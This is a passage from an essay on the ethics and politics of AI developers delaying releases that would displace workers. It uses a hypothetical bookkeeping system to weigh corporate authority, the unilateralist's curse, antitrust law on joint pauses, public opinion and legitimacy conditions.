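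Their strategy depends on fast automation. If jobs disappear slowly, they argue, new work appears, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. A sudden shock could unite workers across countries, and small businesses might join them. Workers, they write, "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", so people who want a ban might support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that would soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income.

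The obvious objection is that this strategy lets people suffer, and even tries to worsen their suffering, for a political result that may never come. Sterri and Skjelbred grant that it is "at the very least, ethically dubious". They reply that society usually accepts automation as a permissible way of harming people, if firms follow basic procedures such as giving notice, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They think this makes the strategy better than exploiting accidents.

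This reply defends an employer who automates to produce things more cheaply. It is a much weaker defense of a campaigner who opposes wage insurance so that dismissed bookkeepers will be angrier, because the campaign depends on their hardship, which is only a side effect of the employer's plan. The long-run benefits are also a weaker excuse for someone who hopes to stop the technology, although people would keep the gains from existing AI if only future research were banned.

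The strategy might not work either. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They add that the same community would need some members to speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and the plan could collapse if the public learned of it. When British handloom weavers rioted in 1826, the government still protected the power looms.

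Sterri and Skjelbred have a good reply to people who want to slow automation. If a government banned only the use of AI, investors could keep funding research, and the temptation to lift the ban would grow with each better model. When the ban ended, unemployment would rise much more sharply than if employers had automated gradually.

A developer can let politicians see the effects of AI without using anyone's suffering as political pressure. It can release a product for ordinary reasons, publish honest figures on the jobs the product replaces, and support help for the people who lose them.

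### What someone could do with four months

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Toner was writing about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and argued that society can't hold back such a capability forever and should use the buffer to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, similarly argues that controlling who has a given system gets harder as more developers become able to build it, so people should also work on reducing the harm it does once it has spread. The paper recommends a repeated cycle of identifying risks, developing responses and putting them into practice.

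People have used such a lead in cybersecurity. Before Anthropic released its Mythos model to the public, partners in its Project Glasswing used it to find and fix software bugs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The number of disclosures doesn't measure how many attacks this work prevented, but it shows that people with a clear task can do a great deal in a few months.

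Preparing for job losses is slower, because a company can repair its own software in days but can't repair the labour market. Some useful steps would still fit into four months:

- Employers could give longer notice. American federal law generally requires larger firms to give 60 days' notice of a mass lay-off, and a four-month window would allow twice that.
- Governments could prepare payments to displaced workers. When Congress passed its pandemic relief law in March 2020, the first payments reached people's bank accounts within about three weeks, although many states were slow to pay unemployment benefits.
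- Colleges and workers could begin retraining. Few people could finish a course, but they could choose one and apply for a grant. If the announcement came before the autumn intake, it would also reach that year's trainee bookkeepers before they enrolled.
- The developer could release the system in one trial region and compare it with a similar region nearby. As with any staged release, the early results would reveal more about dismissals than about wages.

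The developer controls only the trial. The rest depends on employers, colleges and governments, so the developer also has to tell them about the system at the start of the four months.

Repeating the delay wouldn't give workers more and more time. If a developer and its rivals all held back each new model for four months, people would get four months' warning of every release. But the whole series would arrive only four months later, with the same short gaps between models. To widen the gaps, developers would have to slow the research itself or skip some releases.

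## Who has the authority to decide?

Any release date the bookkeeping firm chooses will affect people who had no say in it. Bookkeepers lose pay if the release is early, and employers miss out on savings if it is late. Doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide: the developer, the industry acting together, the state, or the people affected.

A developer can make a wise decision about withholding a capability without having the authority to make it. In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguished three questions about anyone who has power over others: what they use it for, how they exercise it, and whether they are the right people to have it. If a rich resident took over a town's budget and spent it better than the council had, that would answer only the first question. The other residents could still object that they had never chosen this person and couldn't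 inspect the accounts. A developer that picks the ideal release date is open to similar objections if nobody else can examine or change its decision.

### The developer

The simplest argument for letting the developer decide is that it owns the product, and owners can generally choose when to sell. However, owning one system doesn't give the developer authority over a whole occupation. If nine other firms sell similar systems, the developer is deciding only about its own business, but if nobody else can build one, its choice determines how the whole country does its bookkeeping.

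The developer also knows the product best, and it has to choose a release date because a legislature can't decide about a system it has never heard of. These are good reasons for the developer to take the decision seriously, but they don't show that it should have final authority.

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument against managers who pursue social goals. A manager works for the company's owners, who usually want as much profit as the law and ethical custom allow. A manager who gives up profit for a social purpose is spending other people's money. Friedman compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a job for elected governments.

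In the bookkeeping case, if the system would otherwise replace all 100,000 bookkeepers, each year of delay costs employers $2.5 billion in savings and the firm's owners $500 million in profit. The manager in effect imposes a $3 billion annual tax for the bookkeepers' benefit without a vote by any legislature.

Releasing the system also moves billions of dollars between people who were not consulted. Friedman could answer that a firm that releases a lawful product is following rules that voters can change, so release has a kind of mandate that delay lacks. He also rejected the argument that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, because he thought people who make it have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get their way by undemocratic means.

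That answer works best when voters have had a chance to consider the question. A majority that doesn't know the bookkeeping system exists hasn't refused to protect anyone from it. The firm can let voters decide by announcing the system and promising to release it in a year unless the legislature intervenes. If it delays the release in secret instead, it does what Friedman objected to.

Friedman also allowed that owners may want something besides profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so their investors should not be surprised if they give up some profit for that purpose. But in the bookkeeping example, the owners bear only a sixth of the cost, and customers bear the rest. Friedman had little objection to sole proprietors spending their own money on good causes, partly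 because a small business rarely has enough market power to impose large costs on its customers.

A developer with a long lead does have that power. If rivals release the same capability within months, its delay taxes and protects hardly anyone. But a delay long enough to help bookkeepers also leaves customers unable to get the capability elsewhere. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest in the same cases where a delay would achieve something.

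Friedman also doubted that managers would know how to spend the money well, since running a company doesn't make someone an expert on inflation. It doesn't make them an expert on labour markets either. AI developers do have data on how employers use their models that no ministry can match, but they can share those data without setting employment policy.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares an AI company releasing a model that might destroy humanity to a taxi driver at a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström thinks the company has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver, who, unlike the company, asked for permission.

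Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think every person affected must agree, because if everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affected many people. Even if AI kills nobody, he expects it to severely disrupt the whole labour market, and he thinks going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone.

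The argument is weaker when the risk is disruption, because waiting does more harm. The family in the taxi loses only five minutes by refusing, but a city that keeps out driverless taxis to protect drivers' jobs exposes pedestrians to more crashes. The pedestrians haven't consented to that risk, so lack of consent counts against keeping the taxis out as well as letting them in. A government can also compensate drivers for lost pay, but it can't reverse deaths from crashes.

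Häggström's argument applies better to AI as a whole than to a single product. He points out that if each new model carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. Job losses can build up in the same way. An automated bookkeeper or translator looks like ordinary competition, and nobody would expect a public vote on either. But a hundred such products could change how most people earn a living, and voters might reasonably expect a say in that.

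### When any one actor can release or block

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, leaving each to decide alone would produce too many releases. Suppose five developers have each built a bookkeeping system, and releasing even one this year would do more harm than good. Each developer independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one releases its system.

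*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Actors who can each act alone | Chance that at least one makes the mistake, if p is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
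| 10 | 89% |

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one actor can block a release, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Suppose the release would do good, but five agencies must all approve it, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is 67 per cent. If the five developers or agencies took a majority vote instead, the chance of a mistake would be only about 6 per cent in either case.

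Any one AI developer can usually make a capability public without the agreement of the others. By contrast, patients in a given country can get a new medicine only if both the company and the regulator agree.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when actors can't hold a vote, a developer inclined to release should imagine that it is the only one in favour, because its decision matters only in that case. The others' reluctance would then be evidence that it had overlooked something. In their numerical example with four actors, each should go ahead only if the benefit it estimates is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

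The model assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all five developers rely on the same flawed forecast of job losses, they will make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't correct it. Profit worsens the problem by giving each developer a reason to believe the optimistic estimate.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. A firm that expected an automated bookkeeper to do harm may never have built one, so a vote among the firms that did would leave out the sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and the case for including everyone the decision affects. They add that obeying national laws may only move the problem from firms to countries, because the most enthusiastic country will then be the one that permits the project.

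Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Mavericks started many things that people now regard as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that past societies were often too deferential. That reply has some force for AI companies, because they are not too deferential.

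### The industry acting together

If the developers voted and kept to the result, they would avoid the curse, but they might break the law in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects on competition of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is in form an agreement to limit output, because the developers agree to stop making and selling products.

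Good intentions may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional code that barred engineers from making competitive bids. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that judges should consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. It called the safety defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

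A pact to protect bookkeepers would probably be harder to defend than the engineers' code. The engineers could at least argue that their clients would get sounder buildings, while the pact would deny customers a better product for the bookkeepers' benefit.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how developers arrange a pause. A developer that pauses alone faces little risk because it has made no agreement, while a formal pact is the riskiest arrangement. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with an outside auditor who decides when to pause, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. Whatever makes a pause work, such as binding commitments and penalties for cheating, also helps to prove that an illegal agreement exists. The law therefore leaves developers free to delay alone, but doing so achieves little when rivals are close behind.

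Four subscribers to AI services have sued, accusing AI companies of agreeing in September 2026 to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies largely on Amodei's call for a slowdown and on the other companies' leaders endorsing it publicly the same day. The plaintiffs say they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

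Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. He has had little encouragement. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

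Regulators suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

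Most antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption, although many would like official guidance. One specialist consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if regulators let safety excuse a loss of competition, they would have to consider many other social goals. Protecting jobs would presumably be one of the first of these goals.

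European law is slightly more permissive. It can excuse an agreement whose benefits outweigh its effect on competition, but only if consumers get a fair share of those benefits. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority rejected a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. It estimated that shoppers valued the improvement at €0.82 a kilogram, while the extra cost was €1.46. Employers would probably value the survival of bookkeepers' jobs at much less than the $25,000 a year they could save on each job.

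An agreement on high prices would be even more suspicious than a pause. In Lehr and Restrepo's pricing model, four competing firms would charge about $32,300 for the bookkeeping system, and a single firm that wanted only profit would charge $39,400. If the four agreed to charge $39,400 for the sake of stability, bookkeepers would earn $7,100 more, but the firms' margin on each system would rise from $2,300 to $9,400, and the price would be exactly what a cartel would choose. Even if the firms proved their sincerity by giving the extra money to displaced bookkeepers, American courts would still treat the agreement as price-fixing.

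### What the public wants and legislators propose

A statute would solve most of the antitrust problem, because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A legislature also has the mandate that Friedman thought managers lacked, and it can tax those who gain to compensate those who lose. It can also overrule a developer that withholds too much, as the French government did with RU-486.

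Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, most adults thought AI was developing too fast. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. These questions don't separate fear of job losses from fear of accidents or misuse, so they are weak evidence of support for withholding a safe product.

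In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. About seven in ten people with no more than a high-school education agreed, compared with about four in ten college graduates. At the time, many people expected robots to threaten manual work most, so graduates might answer differently now that AI can do much of their own work. Pew also didn't tell people about the downsides of such limits, and some might change their minds on learning that they would pay more for a lawyer or wait longer for a safer taxi.

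Legislators have mostly proposed to measure or soften job losses. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the jobs they cut because of AI. SB 951, a 2026 California bill, proposed giving workers 90 days' notice before technology displaces them.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further and called for a moratorium on new data centres, to give "democracy a chance to catch up". He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one in March 2026. A moratorium would slow every use of AI that needs more computing power, including medical research, but would not restrict the models that employers can already buy. None of these bills would stop a developer from releasing a particular product because it threatened jobs.

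Tawil points out that the federal government, by contrast, wants to speed up both the development and the spread of AI, which some policymakers see as necessary to beat China. A developer that delays to protect jobs is therefore doing what the elected government has chosen not to do, and Friedman would have called that a misuse of the manager's position. But voters elect a president for many reasons, and the polls suggest that most of them may disagree with the current president on this question.

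### Where governments fall short

Established companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose a law requires anyone who sells automated bookkeeping to pay for a $50 million study of its effect on employment. A developer that sells 100,000 systems a year at a $5,000 margin can pay for the study with about five weeks' profit. A start-up that sells 2,000 earns $10 million a year and may have to give up. The law would then remove a competitor while hardly delaying the large developer. Established workers can also shape rules to suit themselves, at the expense of customers and people who want to enter the trade.

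Legislatures are also slow. Congress began considering bills to require notice of factory closures in the early 1970s but didn't pass one until 1988. AI companies now release new models within weeks of each other. A legislature can partly make up for this by passing a general rule in advance, such as wage insurance that starts automatically when pay in an occupation falls by a fifth, so that it doesn't have to debate each product.

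Governments answer to their own citizens. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, yet its laws would govern most of the leading AI developers. Foreigners affected by a release cannot vote in American elections. If Congress delayed the bookkeeping system, it would have a mandate from the bookkeepers it protected but not from the small traders abroad who had to wait.

### The people affected

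Asking everyone affected would fill some of these gaps, but a simple vote may treat the bookkeepers badly. Suppose employers pass on all their savings, and 50 million adults each gain $50 a year while 100,000 bookkeepers each lose $25,000. Total gains and total losses are both $2.5 billion. In a referendum the bookkeepers would lose by 500 to 1, although each has 500 times as much at stake. If only bookkeepers could vote, they would block the system permanently.

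Negotiation takes account of how much each side has at stake. In German firms with more than 20 employees and an elected works council, the employer must negotiate with the council before making a major change, such as introducing fundamentally new working methods. The council can't stop the change, but if the change would seriously harm the staff, the council can usually insist on a "social plan", which often includes severance pay or retraining. If the two sides can't agree on the plan's terms, an arbitration board settles them.

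Works councils deal with employers, however, so they don't represent self-employed bookkeepers or customers. A developer that wanted to consult everyone affected would have to decide whom to invite, and that choice would give it considerable power.

### Conditions for whoever decides

Some writers therefore concentrate on how decision-makers should behave, whoever they are. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin considered a similar problem with American health insurers, private companies that refused to pay for some treatments even though patients had given them no mandate to decide. They proposed that insurers should publish their reasons, which fair-minded people should be able to accept as relevant. Patients should be able to appeal, insurers should revise their rules when new evidence appears, and someone should enforce these requirements.

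Lazar similarly argues that people who govern others owe the whole community an explanation, because citizens can't otherwise judge whether the power over them is legitimate. By this standard, a bookkeeping firm that explained its delay only to its investors or to a minister would not have done enough.

A delay also needs an end. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The moratorium lasted less than a year, partly because everybody knew what had to happen before it could be lifted.

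Outside review matters because a developer's stated reasons for withholding a capability may be false. Amodei has proposed that every leading AI company give independent evaluators employee-like access, which some bank supervisors have, so that they can verify safety commitments. They could also check whether a company that says it is withholding a system to protect bookkeepers is using that system in its own accounting business. The evaluators would be more convincing if someone other than the company chose and paid them.

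The bookkeeping firm could meet these conditions by announcing a one-year delay and its reasons, with an outside panel to hear appeals. A small charity that spends a third of its budget on a bookkeeper could ask the panel for early access. The firm would release the system at the end of the year unless elected legislators had voted to extend the delay.

Publicity also carries a legal risk, as the subscribers' lawsuit shows. If a developer announces that it will wait as long as its rivals do, a court may treat the announcement as an offer and the rivals' public replies as acceptance. The developer is safer if it gives reasons that concern only its own product and sets a date that doesn't depend on anyone else. If the delay makes sense only when rivals also wait, the developer should ask a government to require all of them to do so.
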